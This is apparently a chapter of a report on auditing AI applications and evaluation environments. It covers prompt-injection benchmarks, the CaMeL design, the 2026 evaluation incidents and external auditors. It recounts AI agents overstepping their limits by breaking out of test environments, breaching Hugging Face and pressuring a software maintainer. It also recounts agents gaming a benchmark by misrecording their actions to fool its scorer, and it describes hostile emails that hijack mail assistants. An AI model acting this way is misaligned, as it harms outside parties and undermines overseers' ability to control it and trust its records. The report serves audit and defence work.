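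The organisers then turned the best attacks into a benchmark called ART. With one attempt per type of harmful behaviour, models broke the rules for 20% to 60% of the types. After ten attempts, most models had failed on nearly all of them. But by July 2026, Anthropic had stopped reporting ART results because its newer models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, and the benchmark could no longer distinguish between them.

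Gray Swan's next competition concentrated on indirect injection. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack counted as successful only if the agent performed the harmful action and, in most scenarios, gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, a marketing email contained instructions for the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

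These rates depend heavily on how the organisers count. The 0.5% for Opus 4.5 includes every failed experiment by every participant, skilled or not. When Dziemian and colleagues tried a selection of attacks that had already worked on at least one model, 2.5% succeeded against Opus 4.5. Gray Swan's separate test with very strong attacks gave 4.7%, about nine times the lowest rate for the same model.

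The attackers could see the conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, which a stranger usually would not. However, they had to succeed within a single turn and could not respond to what the agent did. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind and warn against reading them as measures of security in real products.

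The scores are still useful for comparing models. The 44 selected attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models in the competition, with success rates from 44% to 81% depending on the model, but none of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. If the mail company replaced a resistant model with a much less resistant one and changed nothing else, it should expect more attacks to succeed. It can't judge resistance from general ability, however. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that the number of successful attacks was not consistently related to the models' capability.

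### Rates in 2026

Anthropic's July 2026 card uses a newer Gray Swan benchmark with 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. Against Opus 5, attackers had a 0.2% chance of succeeding with a single attempt and a 2.0% chance with 15 attempts. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they had a 3.1% chance with a single attempt and a 20.0% chance with 15. Anthropic ran this comparison itself and has a commercial interest in the result. It tested its own models without extra safeguards, while its competitors' public services may have included some.

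Even a ranking of models can change with the kind of application. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded against three Anthropic models with extended reasoning on and no additional safeguards.

| Model | Coding | Operating a screen | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |

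Someone choosing a model for a coding tool might see little difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5, but in a browser, Mythos 5 failed eight times as often. A result for one kind of application may therefore not carry over to another. The mail assistant reads messages and fetches web pages, so the coding result is probably the least relevant to it. The columns come from different attackers and scenarios, so they don't show that browsers themselves are more dangerous.

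Some tests are moving closer to real products. In November 2026, the AI developer Reflection was taking part in a three-week Gray Swan competition against "production agent harnesses", the software that runs agents for real users. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) calls it the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind so far. Such a competition can show how a model and its harness behave together, but the mail company's permissions and code would still differ from those tested.

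### Two assistants

Permissions can matter more than any of these scores, as two hypothetical mail assistants illustrate. Assistant A uses a resistant model that follows the instructions in only 0.2% of hostile emails. It can read the mailbox and send messages, and its code sends whatever the model requests. Assistant B uses a weak model that follows the instructions in 30% of hostile emails. It can read the mailbox, but it can't send mail, fetch pages, change messages or save notes, and it shows its summaries as plain text.

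An attacker sends each assistant 100 different emails asking for the customer's tax documents. If the attempts are independent, the resistant model has about an 18% chance of obeying at least once, and the weak model is almost certain to. But when the weak model obeys, the documents appear only in a summary on the customer's own screen.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Model obeys one hostile email | 0.2% | 30% |
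| Model obeys at least one of 100 | 18% | Almost 100% |
| Assistant can send data out | Yes | No |
| Attacker receives the documents | 18% | 0%, if the restrictions work |

The chance of theft per attempt is *p* × *q*, where *q* is the chance that the application lets the documents out once the model has obeyed. For Assistant A, *q* is 1. If the company added a confirmation screen and customers wrongly approved 5% of malicious requests, the chance of theft per attempt would fall from 0.2% to 0.01%, the same reduction as making the model 20 times as resistant. The 5% is only an illustration, and the company would need to measure this rate among its own customers.

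A small change to the software could also reverse the comparison. If the company let Assistant B load images from any web address, data could leave as it did in EchoLeak, and *q* might rise from 0 to nearly 1. The chance of theft per email would then be close to 30%, although the model's test score would not change.

Assistant B can't reply to a supplier, so some customers would find it much less useful. It is also more likely to repeat an attacker's false bank details in a summary, and removing the send function doesn't prevent that. The model's resistance matters a great deal for this kind of harm, so Assistant A is much safer here.

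### How the application changes the model's behaviour

The comparison treated *p* as a property of the model, but the application can also change *p*. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) collects earlier findings on safety, mainly about whether models refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning a model (training it further on new examples) can weaken its safety behaviour even when the examples are harmless. Adding document retrieval or making small changes to the wording or length of the system prompt can also make a model less safe.

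Goh and colleagues at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, tested two chatbots before release by sending prompts to the complete applications and examining the answers. They used 1,600 basic prompts and 33,600 harder ones, made by applying attack templates to the basic set. The two responded very differently, which they attribute to the chatbots' configurations and contexts. They don't publish the scores, so readers can't judge the size of the difference or separate the effects of individual components.

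The tests covered topics such as hate speech, political content and unqualified medical advice, so they were safety evaluations rather than security audits. Goh and colleagues warn against relying on the score alone, because a perfect score doesn't rule out failures, and an application with a poor score may still be acceptable if other measures, such as requiring users to log in, reduce the risk.

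Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email a real mail assistant built on Claude Opus 4.6 and try to make it reveal a secret. The system prompt told the model never to reveal passwords, run commands or send data out because of something in an email. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none of them obtained the secret. If those attempts were a fair sample of what an attacker might try, the true success rate would probably be below 0.05%. At exactly that rate, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 1,400 independent attempts.

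The challenge did not test the model without the special instructions, so the result may be due mostly to the model. The adaptive tests by Nasr and colleagues suggest that instructions alone give little protection. Willison was surprised by the result, but still advises against using such an assistant where an injection could cause irreversible damage. The volume of mail led Google to suspend an account used in the challenge. Real attackers who send thousands of messages may also attract attention, so limits on incoming mail and good monitoring can reduce the number of attempts they get.

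Filters can affect an application's security more than the choice of model. In Anthropic's browser test, attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Mythos 5 without additional safeguards. With the company's strongest safeguards, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios. One safeguard checks incoming content for hidden instructions, and another blocks dangerous actions. Anthropic's description doesn't make clear whether the attackers could study these safeguards and adapt to them, so the result may overstate the protection they provide.

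Filters don't always help this much. When Claude Opus 4.8 operated a screen with extended reasoning on, the check for hidden instructions reduced the success rate only from 7.14% to 5.11%. At least one attack succeeded in eight of 14 scenarios with the check and seven without it, a difference small enough to be chance. A newer model can also be easier to attack. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 somewhat less resistant than Opus 4.7 in several agent settings, but reported that safeguards closed the gap in practice. A customer who upgraded an application without those safeguards would not have had that protection.

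A model test can also use the categories of an application audit without examining an application. In *Benchmarking Llama Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, Shahin and Alsmadi (2026) gave ten models 100 hostile prompts, ten for each entry on OWASP's list, and asked whether each prompt was safe. One small Llama model scored 100% on supply chain risks because it labelled all ten prompts on the subject unsafe. Since every prompt was hostile, a program that always printed "unsafe" would have scored 100% in every category. An auditor would want to know whether an application loads tampered components, and the model's answers cannot establish that.

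### Limiting the damage by design

Assistant B is safe from data theft because it can do very little. Developers would prefer one that can still send mail but can't be redirected by the messages it reads. Dziemian and colleagues call for designs that keep outside text from controlling what an agent does. One of the best known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Five members of that team also worked on *The Attacker Moves Second*.

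CaMeL divides the work between two models and a piece of ordinary software. Suppose the customer asks the mail assistant to find the printer's latest invoice and forward it to the bookkeeper:

1. The planning model sees the customer's request but none of the emails. It writes a short program that finds the latest message from the printer, identifies the invoice, looks up the bookkeeper in the address book and sends the invoice there.
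2. A reading model examines the printer's message and returns the information the program needs. It has no tools, so it can't search for other documents or send anything.
3. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program. It records where each piece of data came from and who may receive it.
4. Before each action, the interpreter checks these records against the company's security rules. It might allow the invoice to go to an address from the customer's address book, but block an address that came from an email or ask the customer to approve it.

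If the printer's message contains an instruction to forward tax documents to a stranger, that instruction may well corrupt the reading model's output. The reading model could return the wrong invoice number, but it can't add a step to the program, because the planning model chooses the steps and never receives the hostile text. This protection doesn't depend on the reading model's attack success rate, and an auditor can check it by examining the interpreter and its rules.

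This security has drawbacks. On the AgentDojo benchmark, which CAISI also used in its tests, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. It also needed nearly three times as many tokens, which makes each task slower and more expensive. These figures are from 2025, and newer models may write better plans. Someone also has to write and maintain the security rules. Rules that are too strict will produce so many approval requests that customers may stop reading them.

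The design doesn't fit well with tasks whose steps the planning model can't know in advance, such as when a customer asks the assistant to do whatever a colleague's email requests. CaMeL also doesn't guarantee that information from an email is true, so a hostile message could still make the reading model produce a false summary or report the wrong amount on an invoice. The mail company would need other checks for those problems, such as comparing new payment details with the supplier's existing record.

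### What a clean audit says about the model

You can infer little about what the mail assistant's model can do from a clean audit of the assistant. Assistant B could pass with Claude Mythos 5.1 or with a small model that can't write exploits, because the main checks cover the assistant's access rules, display and code.

Bayes' rule gives a more precise reason. It updates the odds that a model has a dangerous capability by multiplying them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the model has the capability divided by the probability of the same evidence if it doesn't. A clean audit of Assistant B is about equally likely in either case, so the ratio is close to 1 and the odds hardly change. The same reasoning applies to tendencies. If the assistant can't send mail, the auditor won't discover whether the model would misuse that ability.

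An auditor can learn more about a model when the application gives it more freedom. If the model can run code, the auditor may see it break out of its isolated environment, which would be strong evidence of a dangerous capability. If the model stays inside, that is much weaker evidence that it lacks the capability, because the environment may be secure or the model may not have tried to escape.

The mail company's clean audit therefore doesn't show that the same model would be safe in a coding agent with access to a company's servers. The coding agent would need its own audit, and its developers would need evaluations of the model's hacking ability and behaviour.

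## Can a model evaluation itself cause a security breach?

To evaluate a model's hacking ability, evaluators must give it something to hack. They place the model in a test environment, meaning the software, network and accounts it works within, and supply tools for running code. They often switch off the filters that would block hacking. If the environment has a flaw, the model may attack systems unrelated to the test.

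Model evaluations caused security breaches several times in 2026. Like the mail assistant, a test environment has tools, permissions and hosting, but the agent inside it may be far more capable and less restricted. The environment therefore needs its own security audit.

### The breach of Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the attack had come from one of its own evaluations. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models must exploit flaws in software. The models being tested included GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

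The models had no direct internet connection, but they could install software packages through an internet-connected service inside OpenAI's network. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the service to get online. They also used it to exchange messages between runs that were supposed to be separate. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed on the internet, and the intrusion followed.

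Agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, obtained some private data and collected credentials for internal systems. The incident also affected a customer of the cloud company Modal and people with accounts on outside services. By 19 July, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its products or its customers' data.

The agents were trying to cheat on the benchmark, but the break-in gained them nothing. Most already had the answers they needed. They had read the benchmark's published paper and were trying to get past an extra check that OpenAI's version did not include. The difficulty of the tasks also contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages.

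### Which controls failed

OpenAI's first statement described the environment as "highly isolated", but the isolation depended on a single shared service having no exploitable flaws. That service also weakened the separation between runs, because agents in different runs could all write to it.

OpenAI already used automated monitors to read its models' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring during the investigation using what it had learned from the incident.

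An earlier alert might not have been enough, because staff had already received several warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. A security tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the package service. The security team opened an incident the next day, closed the route it knew about and rebuilt the service, but the people leading the response did not know about the agents' messages. The evaluations resumed, and by 8 July agents were online again. OpenAI began stopping the runs on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the breach.

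Filters that block hacking would have distorted the measurement, but evaluators could have kept other protections, such as a monitor for activity outside the environment. OpenAI later found that using ChatGPT's normal system prompt and surrounding software could make models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. If models score about as well on the intended tasks with that prompt and software, evaluators have little reason to remove them.

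In August, OpenAI said it was building more isolated environments so that a break-in at one service would no longer open a path to the internet. It also began requiring reasoning monitors whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluations. After a severe alert, staff must now pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Under that rule, uncertainty like that of 27 June would lead to a pause.

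### Two outside testing partners

Evaluations at two outside organisations also went wrong in July. In the first, run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its task. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers all 122 runs of the exercise, which involved seven models. It records such behaviour in ten runs, including one with GPT-5.6 Sol. Between 25 and 28 July, these two models took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

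AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet to let them download tools, so they did not escape from anything. The task prompt specified which networks they could attack but not how they could use the internet, and no technical control enforced the limit on attacks. In some runs, a faulty prompt also implied that the task could not be solved within its scope. AISI accepts that it failed to reconsider the risk of internet access quickly enough as models improved. Its test began four days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach.

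AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual outgoing traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began. Staff ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. Later that day, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI disabled access to the models for all users and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI now requires a reason for any internet access and is adding finer network controls, along with monitoring that can block actions during a run. It is also checking that tasks can be solved as intended and reviewing past evaluations for similar behaviour.

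The second organisation was Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers. In a statement of 4 August, OpenAI (2026) explains that Irregular meant its test environment to be offline and told the models that it was, but a configuration error had left it connected to the internet. The fictional target of one exercise happened to share its name with a real website, so a model attacked the real site through a basic flaw, then found and used credentials for operating it. Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July and paused the evaluations. It had found no impact beyond the site's own data, although its review was still under way. The same environment had produced related incidents with other developers' models.

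Irregular could have found this error before the exercise by trying to open a public web page from inside the environment. It could also have given the target a name ending in ".test", which internet standards reserve for testing, so that the name could not match a real site.

### What the outside investigators examined

OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to help check its account of the intrusion. It also invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the research organisation Redwood Research to study how the agents behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms and results of that work.

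The agreement, reached on 29 July, set seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they collaborated and whether the benchmark contributed. The investigation covered the period from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators were not asked to judge OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, or the company's own investigation and repairs.

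The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two. They received about 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board and roughly 1,300 transcripts that included the models' reasoning, and they spoke in depth with nine researchers. They could not run the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves. METR took no payment, though OpenAI supplied free use of its models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators state that, apart from the redactions they mention, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

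They concluded that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Impossible tasks had led agents to look for ways to cheat. In their reasoning, the agents often described the attack as out of scope or unethical, yet most of those active on the message board at its height took part.

In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had deliberately misrecorded actions, in what appeared to be small tests. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, wrote to OpenAI that agents had tampered with records to avoid detection. The investigators' account is narrower. In the cases they saw, the agents' reasoning was about fooling the benchmark's automated scorer, not people, though the records would still have misled anyone who relied on them.

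The counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable. The investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages and estimated that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Many transcripts had gaps, so the transcripts contained a little over 90% of it. The account of the agents' reasoning is less certain. There was far too much text for three people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. They found errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them.

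Casar also objected that the investigators had only supervised access and could not examine the events of May or those after 13 July. The investigation explains what the agents did but does not establish whether the repaired environment is secure, which a security audit would have to test separately. Shortly after OpenAI's July announcement, METR had proposed that AI companies log such incidents and let independent investigators examine the causes of the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

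### OpenAI's later containment measures

Despite the August changes, another failure occurred on 20 September, when a research model exploited a configuration error in a restricted training environment and gained limited internet access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

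In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described offline environments for training and evaluation. OpenAI had used its strongest models to attack these environments, and the models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks.

OpenAI set out its current system on 18 November in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) summarises the main measures:

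- Models train without live internet access, and teams of models repeatedly try to break out.
- Monitors cover all activity by the most advanced research models.
- If a model reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically.
- A central control system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt a job, and it also stops output from these research models if the system itself becomes unavailable.
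- Employees can propose incidents for public disclosure, and a safety advisory group settles disagreements.

Stopping work when the control system breaks is a sound design, because a fault then causes a delay instead of an unsupervised run. OpenAI does not claim its environments are impossible to breach. The 35-second figure comes from the company, but an outside auditor could easily check it by timing the response to an unannounced order to halt.

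### What an auditor should check

The failures of 2026 suggest five checks for any environment in which a capable agent runs.

| Control | What the auditor does | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | Tries to reach a public website, another run and the internal network from inside, then repeats this with full control of each shared service | Every attempt fails |
| Scoped credentials | Collects every password, key and token available inside and tries it elsewhere | Each one works only for its own run and expires when the run ends |
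| Logging | Performs a known series of actions, then tries to alter the record from inside | A complete copy outside the environment stays unchanged |
| Stop mechanism | Triggers a severe alert without warning, then repeats the test with the automatic shutdown disabled | The run stops within the promised time, and on-call staff can stop it by hand |
| Notification | Gives staff a mock incident involving a stranger's website | They identify and contact the site's owner, the model's developer and any relevant authority by the agreed deadline |

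The auditor in the network test needs control of the shared services. OpenAI had tested its environment before the breach, but the agents used flaws that nobody knew about, so the environment could have passed a search for known weaknesses. An auditor who starts with control of the package service doesn't need to find those flaws. The mail assistant's auditor likewise starts by assuming that the model obeys an attacker.

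Some evaluations need an internet connection, as AISI's did. For these, the auditor should ask for a list of permitted destinations and try to reach destinations that aren't on it. The auditor should also check that a person or software monitors the run live.

These checks also apply to the audit of the mail assistant. The auditor attacks a test copy with hostile emails, and that copy may be able to send mail. The address of an invented supplier could belong to a real company, so the auditor should use reserved domain names and block delivery to outside addresses.

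### When an outside evaluator owns the environment

The organisation that runs a test environment controls its network, credentials and logs, so it should bear the main responsibility for containing the model. AISI accepted that its own design choices had partly enabled the July incident. OpenAI's October 2026 policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, proposes that governments require developers, hosting services, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. It does not list evaluators separately, but the same principle would make them responsible for their test environments.

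The developer still shares responsibility, because it supplies the model, decides whether an evaluator may switch off its filters, and may know about earlier incidents that the evaluator does not. After the July cases, OpenAI said it would review how it agrees with outside testers on scope, internet access, reduced safeguards, credentials, monitoring, stopping and notification. The developer and evaluator should settle these points in writing before the first run, including who can order a stop.

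They should also set deadlines for notification. The owner of an affected system needs to know first, because only the owner can change its passwords and check what else happened. Irregular told OpenAI about its incident on 29 July. AISI detected its incident on 28 July, but OpenAI says it learned only on 3 August that its model was involved. Developers can be much slower to notify others. In June, an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government portal for health statistics, and TechSpot reports that the authorities were not told until September.

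Legal responsibility is less settled. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over its agents' attacks. According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), the state calls the Hugging Face breach "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested dangerous models in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment". It also accuses the company of withholding details of other incidents. Katz (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, reports more than 80 alleged escapes. The state has yet to prove these allegations. Even if the state wins over the Hugging Face breach, which began in OpenAI's own environment, a court might divide responsibility differently when the environment belongs to an outside evaluator.

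## Who conducts external audits, and how independent are they?

The mail company might hear about a flaw from a firm it hired, or from a stranger who broke in without permission. The leading AI developers also deal with non-profit evaluators and government scientists, who rarely examine small products. These outsiders differ in what they can see, who pays them and whether they can publish unfavorable findings.

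### The main groups

| Group | Typical access | Who pays | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security consultancies | Source code, settings, test accounts and running servers | The audited company | The audited company |
| Accounting and certification firms | Policies, records, staff and evidence that controls work | The audited company | Usually the audited company |
| Non-profit and research evaluators | Models, and sometimes internal documents, records and staff | Often donors, though developers may supply free use of their models | The evaluator, within limits agreed with the developer |
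| Government institutes | Models, sometimes with safeguards off | Taxpayers | The institute, within its agreements and secrecy rules |
| Uninvited researchers and bounty hunters | Whatever an outside attacker can reach | Themselves, their employer, or the company through a bounty | The researcher, unless bounty rules forbid it |

Security consultancies usually get more access to a single product than other external auditors do. When Trail of Bits examined WhatsApp's Private Processing, it had Meta's source code and access to its running machines. However, a client can keep such a report private if it dislikes the findings.

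Accounting and certification firms compare a company's controls with written criteria. An auditor might read the mail company's policy on departing staff, then check whether five former employees' accounts still work. This can show that a company follows its own rules, but it may not reveal that a hostile email can make the assistant send out tax documents. Professional services firms have also begun to work directly with AI developers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the consulting firm Accenture as one of its evaluators, along with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks.

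Non-profit evaluators mostly study models and the companies that develop them. METR, for example, examines what AI agents can do on their own and whether they might act against their developers' wishes. In a pilot exercise from 16 February to 16 March 2026, it assessed the risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Donations give METR a good deal of financial freedom. In August, it announced that donors had committed about $71 million over the previous six months.

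METR has been cautious about calling itself an auditor. An older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, explains that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Its more recent assessments go much further, but they concentrate on risks from models and agents, so a customer of the mail assistant would learn nothing from them about that product's permissions.

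Government institutes don't depend on fees from the companies they test. AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards. Within a week of noticing the July incident, it published a report that also covered its own mistakes. Anthropic later published its analysis of the incident on the same day as a new one from AISI, so readers could compare the two. Government testing can also lead developers to fix problems before the public uses a model. Brundage and colleagues cite problems that AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found in pre-release testing and that developers then addressed.

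Bounty hunters look for flaws to earn rewards that companies advertise. They see only what an attacker would see, and the company decides how much a flaw is worth. A researcher named Guan reported weaknesses in AI agents from three vendors. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*, Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub at first dismissed the report as a known issue it could not reproduce, then paid $500.

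Customers may not be warned about a flaw that a vendor learns of through a bounty. None of the three vendors published an advisory or gave this flaw a CVE, the public identifier that security tools use to recognise known flaws, though Anthropic did update its documentation. Guan's main concern is that people still running old versions may never learn of the danger, because their scanners have no identifier to look for.

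### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had broken into Anthropic's business systems. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents found ways into systems for sales, human resources and IT. The weaknesses were in business software that Anthropic used, according to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026).

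Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had gained limited access. According to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), the exposed material included meeting notes, details of pay and job offers, Slack messages, and some customers' contact and account details. Anthropic said the intruders did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, its source code or its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained network).

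The two companies disagree about how serious the break-in was and whether Cathedral was entitled to attempt it. According to Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, Anthropic says Cathedral overstated the risk and broke the rules of its bug bounty programme. Cathedral says it followed accepted standards for security research. Anthropic also says its monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed off the access the same day.

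Both sides have reasons to present the incident in their own favour. A break-in at a famous AI company is good publicity for a young security firm. Tangermann also reports links between Cathedral and DOGE, the US government cost-cutting effort once led by Elon Musk, whose own AI business competes with Anthropic. Those links don't show that Musk was involved in the test. Anthropic filed to go public that same month, so it had an interest in making the incident look small.

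The agreed facts show that the weakness existed, but not how much harm a criminal could have done, because that depends on whether Anthropic's monitoring would have stopped a quieter intruder. An independent investigator with access to both companies' logs could probably find out.

A tester's findings can be correct even if the company never gave permission for the test. A hired penetration tester agrees in advance which systems to attack and when to stop, while an uninvited tester decides alone and may end up reading the private data of people who never agreed to take part. But an uninvited tester can also test things that the company would have left out of a contract. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for researchers who act in good faith and follow established good practice. The mail company could reduce the uncertainty for its own product by publishing a list of accounts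 that researchers may attack and requiring them to stop as soon as they reach a real customer's mail.

### Auditing a whole developer

Cathedral's agents got in through ordinary business software, so even a perfect evaluation of Claude would not have revealed the weakness. For this reason, *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, proposes auditing the entire company. The proposal covers developers of "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available.

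The auditors would examine four categories of risk:

- **Intentional misuse:** for example, a criminal uses the system to carry out cyberattacks.
- **Unintended behaviour:** the system pursues the wrong goal or makes harmful errors.
- **Information security:** someone steals a model or users' data.
- **Emergent social phenomena:** people become addicted to AI, for instance, or it contributes to self-harm.

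In each category, the auditors would check whether the company's claims are true. They would also compare its practices with its own policies, relevant regulations and industry best practice.

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole from one tested part. A developer's model might refuse every request to write malicious software, yet be stored on an unlocked server from which a thief could copy it and remove its safeguards. Someone who saw only the refusal score would misjudge the company. Keeping a model from the public doesn't remove the risk either, since the attack on Hugging Face involved an unreleased one. The audit would therefore cover software, computing hardware and how the company makes decisions.

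The paper also argues that an audit of a company building on someone else's model is fully credible only if the underlying model or system has also been audited. For the mail assistant, this applies to confidentiality, because the model developer receives customers' mail, but less to the confirmation screen, which an auditor can check in the mail company's own code.

Audits of this kind would vary in depth, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, not how safe the company is.

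| Level | How the auditor works | What the auditor can conclude | Feasibility in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company | Mainly whether a particular system has certain properties, if that information is accurate | The best existing practice, and the proposed baseline |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the organisation as a whole | How well the company manages its risks, with some trust still necessary | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
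| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and verifies more claims directly | The same with greater confidence, but without ruling out deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Verifies enough to detect a company that is trying to mislead the auditor | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a developer tells its auditor that monitoring software reads everything its agents do. At the lowest level, the auditor might accept a description of the software and test one system that uses it. At the highest level, the auditor would need a way to find out if the developer had hidden unmonitored agents. This is much harder because the auditor has to establish that the records are complete as well as accurate.

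### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed several of them. METR's access has varied between reviews. For the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts and other internal material.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR objected that the survey's sample was too small and its answer options too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because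 its own evaluations, and the lack of any public report of the model automating a key field, supported it.

METR's external review was useful even though METR and Anthropic agreed on the answer, because it found a counting error and a weak argument that readers of the report could easily have missed. Anthropic then planned changes to the report, and METR published a second review alongside its original one so that readers could see what had changed.

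The August 2026 report raised Anthropic's rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings to low, from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about should do little harm, and that the company would probably have noticed severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour.

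On 20 October, Jurkovic and colleagues at METR agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring, one part of the case, was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

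Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues say that its feedback led only to small changes in wording and method and did not change their conclusions. The reviewers used only the internal report, so they could not look for evidence that Anthropic had not written down. Their agreement also depends on the models being fairly weak, so it is a poor guide to later, stronger models.

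A developer can find problems while gathering records for an outside reviewer, before any review begins. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 records of cyber evaluations for cases in which Claude reached the internet, and found three incidents. While assembling records to share with METR in August, staff found a fourth incident in a set of records that the search had missed. Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million records and found nothing else of similar severity.

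### Evaluators inside the company

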